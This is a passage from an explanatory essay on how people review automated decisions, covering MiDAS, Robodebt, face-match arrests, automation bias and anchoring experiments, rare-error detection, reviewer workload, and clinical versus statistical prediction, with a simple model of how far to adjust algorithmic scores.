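Around 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The court record in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had reported, and if the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. MiDAS automatically determined that claimants had committed fraud if they didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice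 answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to mislead the agency. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to establish.

Patti Jo Cahoo received her questionnaire through an online account almost a year after her benefits had ended. She didn't answer, and the agency demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a partial state review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. Eight months later, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final count, after the agency had re-examined 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that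 the software had started and then passed to an investigator. These two rates are the fair comparison between findings made with and without an investigator, though both come from the agency's review of its own work.

The investigators may not be the reason for the 41-point difference, because cases were not assigned to them at random and the ones they received may have been different from the start. The count also leaves out 4,955 cases that claimants had appealed.

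It is also not always clear whether a person decided these cases. The court describes one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, whose file an agency witness attributed to a human examiner. But the log marked each step as "batch", the label for an automatic change, and the steps came within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision-maker overlooked something. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had handled. In 15 percent of them, the agency had obtained new information from the claimant, and in another 7.5 percent, information had arrived after the original decision. For most reversals in the whole review, the agency maintained that people had received money they weren't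 entitled to, but without intending fraud.

Involving a person did not guarantee accuracy, since the agency later withdrew almost half of those findings. The court record suggests that this was because staff deciding a case could apply the same decision rules as the software, including the one that treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. An investigator who followed that rule would have made the same mistake as the software.

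The lawsuit did not settle how accurate the staff were. On appeal in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Chief Judge Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

### Averaged wages and Robodebt

The most common reason for reversal in the interim report, at 72 percent, was a rule about wages. Employers reported pay by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its thirteen weeks. Suppose a woman earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no wages for the other nine. The rule assigns her $400 a week, so she appears to have hidden $400 in each of the nine weeks she claimed.

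A reviewer who checks the total and repeats the division will find no mistake. To find the error, she needs a weekly breakdown of the claimant's pay from the employer, which the agency said was often hard to get. Even if she gets one and clears this claimant, the rule will still lead to false accusations against others. The federal Department of Labor eventually disallowed the practice, which did more to prevent these errors than case reviews could have.

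Australia made the same mistake on a national scale. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, the government averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. Someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to owe money. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not lawfully establish a debt this way, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

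Putting more staff on Robodebt would have helped only if they had been free to reject the averaged income figure and find the real one. If their job was to confirm that the software had averaged correctly, they could have done it without error and still approved every debt.

### False face matches

A face search compares one photograph with a large database and returns the people who look most like the person in it. Reviewing the results is harder than comparing a suspect with a random stranger, because the reviewer sees the closest lookalikes among perhaps millions of people, and the right person may not be in the database.

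In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested how well people check lists of candidates from software used to screen passport applications. Participants had to decide which face, if any, matched the photograph, and they were wrong more than half the time when the photographs showed adults. Passport officers who used such software daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, so people can be more accurate at this task, but experience using the software doesn't seem to be enough to make them so.

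In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft from a shop after software matched a blurred security camera image to his old driving licence photograph. Police had a person check the match by showing a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. But she had seen only the same footage, not the theft itself, so her choice seemed to confirm the match without adding independent evidence. Asking where Williams had been on the day of the theft would have taken longer, but it could have exposed the error.

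### Invented content in generated text

Language models can write fluently about a court case that never took place or a symptom that the patient never had. The text usually contains no implausible value that a reviewer would notice, so the reviewer has to check it against the source.

Some factual errors take more work to catch than others. A reader can check in a minute whether a cited case exists by searching a legal database, but has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. In a clinical summary, omissions take the most work to find, because nothing on the page shows that, for example, an allergy is missing from the list. To be sure that nothing is missing, a doctor must read the whole record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

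Professionals don't reliably do even quick checks, such as looking up a citation. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case over citations that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had added the citations to draft filings, and none of the three had looked them up. Cases like this show that lawyers miss such errors, but the rate is unknown because nobody counts the false citations that lawyers remove before filing.

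In a simulation, researchers know which outputs are wrong, so they can measure what share of the errors people catch. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked twenty practising doctors to review drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The doctors were free to change the drafts, but they sent more than a third of the faulty ones unedited. The study was small and used invented patients, and doctors may be more careful with their own.

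### When people do better, and when a data check does

The Allegheny screeners had a source of facts that the glitch hadn't affected, and a reason to read it before they saw the score. Michigan's investigators could have the same unanswered questionnaire and averaged wages as the software. In the earlier formula, *d*, the share of errors a reviewer reverses, can't exceed the share that her information can reveal. If 72 percent of the errors come from a rule that she must also apply, she can catch at most 28 percent.

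People are also hard to replace when the evidence isn't in any database. Somebody has to talk to a claimant to learn that she never saw the questionnaire, or take the call to hear what a neighbour says about a child.

An automatic check is better than a human one when someone can specify the comparison in advance and it has to be made thousands of times. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed the pattern of the Allegheny glitch by comparing how often each input was zero when the tool ran with how often it was zero in the corrected data. Software could make that comparison every night, but a screener could not, because she sees families one at a time and a zero is normal for many of them. Software can also look up every citation in a brief before a lawyer reads it, and an agency that records why it reverses decisions can notice when most of the reasons are the same.

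But MiDAS was itself an automatic data check. It compared two sets of wage records, which computers do well, and a mismatch was a sensible reason to ask questions. The agency went wrong when it treated the mismatch, or the claimant's silence about it, as proof of fraud. After August 2015 it left fraud decisions to trained staff, who were to contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer had found.

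## Why reviewers miss errors they could have caught

Reviewers miss some errors because the information they have doesn't reveal them, but they also miss errors they could have found by opening one more document. Whether they catch these depends on how they respond to automated advice, how often the advice is wrong, how many cases they have to get through, and how much practice they still have at the task itself.

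### When the aid is silent and when it is wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the automated aid did not report it. For example, a clerk types 42,000 instead of 4,200, the software approves the applicant without raising an alarm, and the loan officer lets the loan go through. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt although other evidence contradicts it, as when the officer confirms the refusal of Adams with the payslip open in front of her.

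*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and had to press the right button at each of 100 events, when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. For half the students, a computer announced the events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the computer could fail but that the gauges and the map never would, so the right answer was always on the screen.

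Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this and related experiments, gives the averages.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 (by subtraction) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events for which it gave no prompt, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong prompts, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

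The aid still helped on balance because it was right so often, but the students added almost nothing by reviewing it. The aid alone would have been right on 88 events, and the students who used it were right on 88.7. They corrected between five and six of its twelve errors, but got about five other events wrong even though its prompts were correct.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it noticed about 81 percent of events when it noticed 94 percent, so their mistakes are hard to blame on too much trust. Mistakes of both kinds were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges. This is only a correlation, and some students may have come up with this explanation after noticing how little they had checked.

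A person may follow a wrong prompt because she doesn't look at the gauge, because she reads it but gives it less weight than the prompt, or because she looks at it without taking in what it shows. Telling people to check addresses only the first of these causes. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some of them they *must* verify every prompt, added the word "Verify" to the prompts shown to half of them, and gave half of the pilots a partner. None of this measurably reduced how often they followed wrong prompts or missed events that the aid didn't flag. Explaining these two kinds of mistake beforehand cut the number of wrong prompts that students followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it didn't help them notice more of the unflagged events.

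Professional pilots in a more realistic simulator behaved like the students, who were working for course credit and may not have cared much about an imaginary aircraft. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the experimenters reminded the pilots before the flight of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning system's alert. When the system falsely reported a fire, virtually all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

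### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgment towards an answer they have already seen, whether it came from a machine or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. This suggests that some of what looks like excessive faith in computers is a more general difficulty with ignoring advice.

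In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong.

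In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. On some of the scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table compares the two experiments.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans without an aneurysm judged normal, no AI | The same scans, with a false AI finding |
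|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments. But even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

The higher mammogram figures, about 80 percent, are for radiologists who had just seen the correct answer. Their unaided accuracy could have been well below that, so the figures don't show that AI reduced accuracy from about 80 percent to 20. The aneurysm experiment did include an unaided baseline, but with only 30 readings in each cell, the most experienced readers may have stayed perfectly steady partly by luck.

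Neither result can be attributed to anchoring alone. To isolate its effect, the researchers would have had to compare radiologists who gave a rating before seeing the suggestion with radiologists who saw the suggestion first. After ten correct suggestions in a row, a radiologist would also have a sensible reason to trust the eleventh.

Forming a view first doesn't fully protect reviewers from accepting an algorithm's errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 doctors' answers to clinical questions with and without a language model's advice. The advice raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when a doctor's unaided answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 65 percent of the time.

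Doctors resisted 92 percent of the wrong advice that came without a supporting citation, but only 35 percent of the wrong advice that came with one. They also accepted more of the good advice when it had a citation (77 percent instead of 34). The questions may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference. But people seem to take a citation as a reason to believe the advice, even when they should read the source.

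Training in AI did not prevent doctors from missing its errors in a randomised trial reported in *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). The doctors had all taken a course on AI. They could consult advice from ChatGPT on six written cases and were free to ignore it. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 percent, while those with sound advice scored about 85 percent. Because both groups saw advice, the gap combines the harm from wrong answers with the benefit the other group got from right ones.

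Explanations have not reliably helped reviewers catch an algorithm's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Seeing the AI's answer first does no harm when the answer is right. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested giving doctors the AI's opinion before they formed their own and giving it afterward. Both arrangements improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources. The order matters most when the advice is wrong, and an average over mostly correct advice can easily hide those cases.

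### Rare errors

People miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

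Reviewers miss errors partly because people learn when to stop looking. If 99 pictures in 100 don't contain the target, a quick "no" is nearly always right, so searchers give up sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they say "yes", so they raise fewer false alarms.

Radiologists show the effect too. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe later slipped mammograms with known results into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in them. When the same cancers appeared in a session where half the images showed cancer, radiologists missed 12 percent.

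This is a problem for anyone reviewing a good algorithm, because errors become rarer as the algorithm improves. Suppose a loan officer reads 10,000 files and misses errors at the rates in the luggage experiment.

| Algorithm's error rate | Errors | Errors she misses | Errors she catches | Files read for each error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 160 | 840 | 12 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 143 |

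The applicants are much better off with the second algorithm, because 30 errors get past her instead of 160. But she catches a smaller share of the errors and puts in twelve times the effort for each one. An organisation that assumes she still catches 84 percent will overestimate how safe its decisions are. It is uncertain how closely this carries over from pictures to loan files. An income of 4,200 for a full-time nurse may be easier to notice than a gun among umbrellas, though a slightly wrong figure may be much harder.

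Some laboratory results may overstate how often reviewers catch errors. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong. A reviewer of well-made software meets far fewer errors, and so has less reason to stay alert for them.

### More cases for each reviewer

A loan officer with ten minutes per file can spend five reading the application and five checking the payslip. If her caseload doubles, she has only five minutes per file, and the payslip check is the obvious step to drop. She can still read every application and sign every decision, so the lender may not be able to tell from its log that she has stopped checking payslips.

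Software companies keep unusually detailed records of this kind of work. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues normally review before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with the help of AI, and they roughly did so within ten months.

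The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. AI reviewers did much of the reviewing that humans no longer did, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests.

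A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so these figures show less visible scrutiny, not necessarily more errors. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign that AI-written changes led to more repairs in the following two weeks. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure counts defects that nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

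Reviewers still checked AI-written code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The main change was in how much work reached a person who had time to review it. These results come from one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, where developers chose when to start using them.

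Extra work can also make reviewers less attentive, even when they don't decide to skip a check. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. They found this in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. The students in the flight simulator had competing tasks of this kind, because the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges only occasional glances.

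### Loss of skill

A reviewer needs some ability to do the task herself, or she has nothing to compare the software's output with. If she relies on the software for long enough, that ability may fade.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations that doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 procedures.

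A drop of six percentage points is large, and automation bias can't explain it, since there was no advice to follow. The endoscopists may have got used to waiting for the software to point things out. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use AI or to go without it, and the centres also became much busier, with the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rising from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer adenomas, and the patients in the second period may have had fewer to find. Three months is rather short for a skill built up over thousands of procedures to decay, so the drop may reflect a change in habits of attention that doctors could reverse.

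The junior call screeners in Allegheny County are a counterexample, since they had never worked without the risk tool and still handled low scores about as well as their senior colleagues. But they still did the part of the work that taught them to recognise a family in danger, whereas an endoscopist who watches for the software's highlights may not be practising the search for adenomas.

### Rejecting good advice

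Reviewers may also reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgment, particularly after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes this tendency, known as algorithm aversion, as the converse of automation bias.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the classic experiments in 2015. In one, participants predicted how well business students would do and chose whether their payment would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how far off they were. They were less willing to choose the model than participants who had not seen its forecasts, even though it made smaller errors than people did. People seem to lose confidence in a machine over errors they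 would forgive in a human forecaster.

A reviewer can easily develop this attitude on the job. A loan officer who handles complaints will meet applicants the software has treated badly, such as Adams and Brook, while thousands of applicants with sound scores never contact her. She could form a very low opinion of software that is right 95 percent of the time. More than half of her overrides must be right to improve accuracy, so when the software is good, rejecting its good advice can do more harm than missing its errors.

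People can also fail to benefit from advice for less emotional reasons. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases and doctors with conventional resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. Some doctors may have distrusted the model, but others may have asked it narrow questions, as they would a search engine, and so never received advice that could have helped them.

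The same people can show both failures. The 46 doctors gave up 35 percent of their correct answers when the language model's answer was wrong, and kept 36 percent of their wrong answers when the model's was right. They had trouble telling good advice from bad, so neither "too trusting" nor "too sceptical" describes the group well. A general instruction to be more careful would have reduced the first mistake but made the second more common.

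### Why judges override and radiologists defer

Researchers disagree about which failure is more common. In their 2026 review of risk assessment in courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find frequent overrides and no evidence that judges use the scores as a shortcut. In the Wisconsin trial, decisions matched the recommendation about 70 percent of the time. They also cite research by Stevenson and Doleac on a sentencing tool in Virginia whose influence on judges declined over the years. They conclude that these findings should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias. The mammogram and language-model experiments seem to support those fears.

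The disagreement is partly about measurement. An override rate shows how often judges depart from the advice, but not whether they do so in the right cases. A judge who rejects 30 percent of recommendations could still be following all the bad ones. In the medical experiments, researchers plant wrong answers and count how many doctors accept them. Researchers cannot ethically give judges false risk scores about real defendants, so the court studies could not detect this kind of deference. This weakens Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's reassurance. They also describe their review as synthetic rather than systematic, and it covers only a few instruments, mostly in American courts.

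But measurement doesn't explain everything, because people predicting crime also respond weakly to advice in the laboratory. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. So the contrast must come partly from differences between the tasks, and not only from the difference between artificial experiments and real life.

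One difference is how much reviewers should trust the advice. A common measure of predictive quality is the AUC, the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Pretrial risk tools score between 0.64 and 0.73 in one systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, so a judge can reasonably treat a defendant's risk score as one consideration among several. The radiologists, by contrast, had just watched their system get ten mammograms out of ten right.

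Judges may also have aims besides accurate prediction, such as keeping a defendant out of jail when the charge is minor. A radiologist has no comparable reason to rate a mammogram differently from what she believes it shows.

The effort of checking also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, links deference to how hard an output is to verify independently. A judge can't verify a prediction of reoffending when she makes her decision, but she can form her own view from the police account of the arrest, the criminal record and sometimes the defendant in front of her. A doctor who doubts a language model's diagnosis may have to work through the whole case again. This factor can't be decisive, though, because the students in the flight simulator could have checked every prompt at a glance.

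Judges may defer to somebody else. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite older research in which judges said that they weighed many factors when setting bail, but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. They also describe an experiment in which a rule using only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the judges. A radiologist working alone with an image and a suggested rating has only the rating as a shortcut, but a judge may already have another one when she sees a risk score. If she ignores the score, she may be relying on that shortcut instead of considering the case afresh.

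Low scores mostly did not mislead the Allegheny screeners, who also had their own evidence and time to form a view before they saw the score.

The loan officer is in a weaker position than the screeners or the judges. She sees the score before she forms her own view, she may have only minutes for each file, and the software is usually right, so she is more likely to defer to it. If the lender let her interview applicants before showing her the score, she would have more information to weigh against it, though that information might not be worth acting on. The American bail judges had that kind of information too, and most of them still did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

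## When knowledge of the individual case should change a sound output

In his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a fact that should overrule a formula. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would reject the forecast, even though the formula may be excellent.

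The formula has no entry for broken legs because they are rare. A researcher could record several hundred evenings out without seeing one. But nobody needs those records to know how a broken leg affects a man's plans. The injury is known for certain, its effect is large and well understood, and the formula can't already have accounted for it.

Most of what a reviewer learns about a person is much weaker than that. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned in *Science* that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula seem to find too many exceptions, and to change more correct conclusions than wrong ones. They thought clinicians might improve on the formula if they departed from it less often, but said that nobody had studied this properly.

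A reviewer can make a formula's forecasts less accurate overall even when every exception she finds is relevant. Suppose the formula gives each of 1,000 men a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema. Five have broken legs and will stay at home, so she gets five more forecasts right by changing theirs. She also learns that fifty others have had an exhausting day, which lowers their chance of going to 70 percent. They are still more likely to go than not. If she predicts that all fifty will stay at home, she will get 15 right, compared with 35 if she had left the forecasts alone. In total, her changes add five correct forecasts and lose twenty.

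### Clinical against statistical prediction

In this literature, "clinical" prediction means that a person combines the information in her head, whether or not she works in a clinic, while in "statistical" or "mechanical" prediction a fixed rule combines it. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies comparing the two, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the rule predicted about as well as the person or better.

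*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a collection of extracts from the book, includes two studies of university counsellors who had more information than the formula used. In the first, Sarbin followed 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their grades by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. The counsellors had both numbers, further test results, an eight-page form completed by the student, and an interview. For men, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with actual grades, compared with 0.45 for the equation (1 is a perfect match). For women, the figures were 0.69 and 0.70. Neither method was significantly better, so the counsellors' extra information gave them no visible advantage.

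The second study, by Melton, is closer to a reviewer's work. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students after interviewing each for 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were not clearly better. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction beforehand, they still tended to do worse than the equation alone, though this result was of only borderline statistical significance. Using the equation did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones. All fourteen were graduate students, so experienced counsellors might have done better.

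*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies on subjects in health and human behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical prediction was substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent. Meehl, in a later preface to his book, put the clinicians' share at no more than 5 percent. In many of the remaining studies the two did about equally well, which matters to an organisation that already employs clinicians and would have to build the formula.

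Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview. This gives some reason to doubt that a loan officer will decide better after talking to Brook, the applicant whose income fell while he nursed his father. She may learn that he has gone back to full pay, but she will also notice whether he is charming, nervous or well dressed, and that could sway her decision.

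Part of the difficulty is that people can notice the facts that matter and still combine them badly. In another study that Meehl describes, skilled judges read interviews with clients and rated each client on several factors. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the clients' later progress fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 in 47 new cases. The judges' own overall predictions, from the same interviews, had no validity.

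None of this is a reason for a reviewer to ignore a decisive fact about a case, such as a broken leg. Such facts are rare by definition, so a clinician who spots every one may barely raise her average accuracy. In *The Actuary's Final Word*, Recht (2025) restates Meehl's result for problems with few possible outcomes and machine-readable data. He also explains the older distinction behind it, between an idiographic approach, which treats every case as unique, and a nomothetic one, which treats every case as a statistic. Counting correct predictions over hundreds of people is a nomothetic test. It is the right way to judge a policy on overrides, but it can't rule out a decisive fact in a particular case.

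### How far to adjust

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of risk assessment in courts provides the basis for a simple model. An algorithm predicts from recorded facts such as age and criminal history. A judge can also use facts that are not in the data, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. But noise also affects her prediction, meaning irrelevant or weakly informative influences such as a defendant's demeanour or her own fatigue. It is hard for her to separate information from noise, since she has to infer remorse partly from demeanour.

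Suppose the score is right on average for people with the same recorded facts. One person's true risk differs from his score by an amount *u* because of unrecorded facts. Across many people, *u* averages zero, and its variance *U* is the average of *u*². The larger *U* is, the more the unrecorded facts matter.

The reviewer cannot observe *u* directly. She perceives *u* + *e*, where *e* is noise that has variance *E*, averages zero and is unrelated to *u*. She then moves the score by a fraction *b* of what she perceives. The error that remains is

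u − b(u + e) = (1 − b)u − be

Squaring this and averaging over many people gives

(1 − b)²U + b²E

The first term comes from private information she has left unused, and the second from noise she has added to the decision. If she leaves every score alone, *b* is zero and the error is *U*. Adjustment therefore reduces the error only if *b* is between zero and 2U/(U + E). The error is smallest when *b* is half that upper limit, U/(U + E).

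Suppose *U* is 1 and *E* is 3, so her impressions contain three times as much noise as information.

| Fraction of the perceived difference she applies | Unused information | Added noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A quarter | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Three quarters | 0.0625 | 1.6875 | 1.75 |
| All of it | 0 | 3 | 3 |

She does best to adjust the output by a quarter of what her impressions suggest, which removes a quarter of the error. Adjusting by half leaves the error unchanged. Adjusting by the full amount triples it, even though her impressions contain information that the algorithm lacks.

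Brook scored 20 percent, and the lender refuses anyone at 15 percent or above. Suppose that after hearing his story the officer believes his true risk is 4 percent, 16 points lower than the score. If her impressions are as noisy as in the table, she should lower the score by a quarter of that difference, to 16 percent, and still refuse him. Many good adjustments will be too small to change a decision, so a reviewer who adjusts scores well may not override decisions often.

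Now suppose Brook brings a letter from his employer confirming that he has been back on full pay for three months. She no longer has to rely on her own opinion of his honesty. If the letter reduces the noise to a third of *U*, the best fraction rises to three quarters. She should take off twelve points, bringing him to 8 percent, and lend him the money. The remaining average error for such cases is 0.25 instead of 0.75. For a broken leg, the noise is close to zero, so she should make almost the full adjustment.

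A letter can't remove all her uncertainty, because she also has to know how much a return to full pay matters. She can't work that out from Brook's case, however well she comes to know him. She would need the lender's records on borrowers who had recovered from a similar setback.

The model leaves out some common mistakes. One is consistently judging people too favourably or too harshly. Melton's counsellors tended to predict higher grades than the students earned, and a kind loan officer may underestimate everybody's risk. If her impressions are off by *m* on average, the error grows by b²m², so she should adjust less. Another mistake is double counting. The officer may be impressed that Brook never missed a payment during his leave, but the software already uses his repayment history, so adjusting for this gives him credit twice for the same payments.

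No reviewer knows her own *U* and *E*, but a lender could estimate what fraction of her perceived adjustment she should apply. Before each decision, she would record how far she thought the applicant's risk was from the score. If applicants she had judged 16 points safer turned out, on average, to be four points safer, she should apply a quarter of the difference she perceives. The outcomes would have to include people she would have refused, or selective labels would distort the estimate.

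### Facts, preferences and fairness

So far, the only reason to change a score has been a missing fact that changes the prediction. Crootof and colleagues describe software that assumes a patient can receive a blood transfusion, and their example also contains a different reason.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patient in ten bleeds heavily during an operation. Of those who bleed, 2 percent die with a transfusion and 30 percent die without one. Bleeding therefore kills 0.2 percent of all patients if blood is available and 3 percent if it isn't. If the alternative is a drug treatment with a 1 percent risk of death, and the two treatments are otherwise equal, software that assumes a supply of blood will recommend the operation. In a clinic without blood, the doctor should choose the drug. She is correcting for a missing fact, much as in the broken-leg example, and with enough patients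 her hospital could check whether those she treated this way survived more often.

A Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions also faces a 3 percent risk from the operation, so his refusal is a missing fact too. But it also affects what he would regard as a good result. Suppose a third treatment had only a 0.1 percent risk of death but always required a transfusion. It would have the best survival rate of the three, but it might still be the worst option for him. His doctor would be right to rule it out, however good its survival rate.

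A patient's preferences can also justify overriding a recommendation when the prediction behind it is sound. A cancer drug may give patients an average of three extra months but leave one in five with permanently numb fingers. A violinist might refuse it. If the software recommended the drug, a hospital that counts only months of life will record her doctor's override as a mistake. The hospital could judge the override more fairly by checking whether the doctor gave her the right figures, found out what she wanted and acted on it.

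A doctor can misjudge what a patient wants, just as a loan officer can misjudge an applicant's risk. A doctor who assumes that an elderly man would prefer comfort to a longer life adds her own noise to the decision. But she can ask him, whereas a loan officer can't learn an applicant's true risk by asking.

Fairness is another reason to depart from an output. Suppose a benefits agency stops payments to anyone who misses an appointment with an adviser, and its software correctly applies the rule to a woman who missed hers because she had been summoned to give evidence in court. The record is accurate, but the rule is meant to identify people who are not looking for work, and whoever wrote it did not account for people called as witnesses.

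Lawyers call this kind of correction equity, which Aristotle described as a correction of the law where it falls short because it is general. Crootof and colleagues say that situational correction can mean applying equity when human experience exceeds our ability to make general rules. They add that some people believe only humans can tell what is fair in an outlying case, but take no position on this belief.

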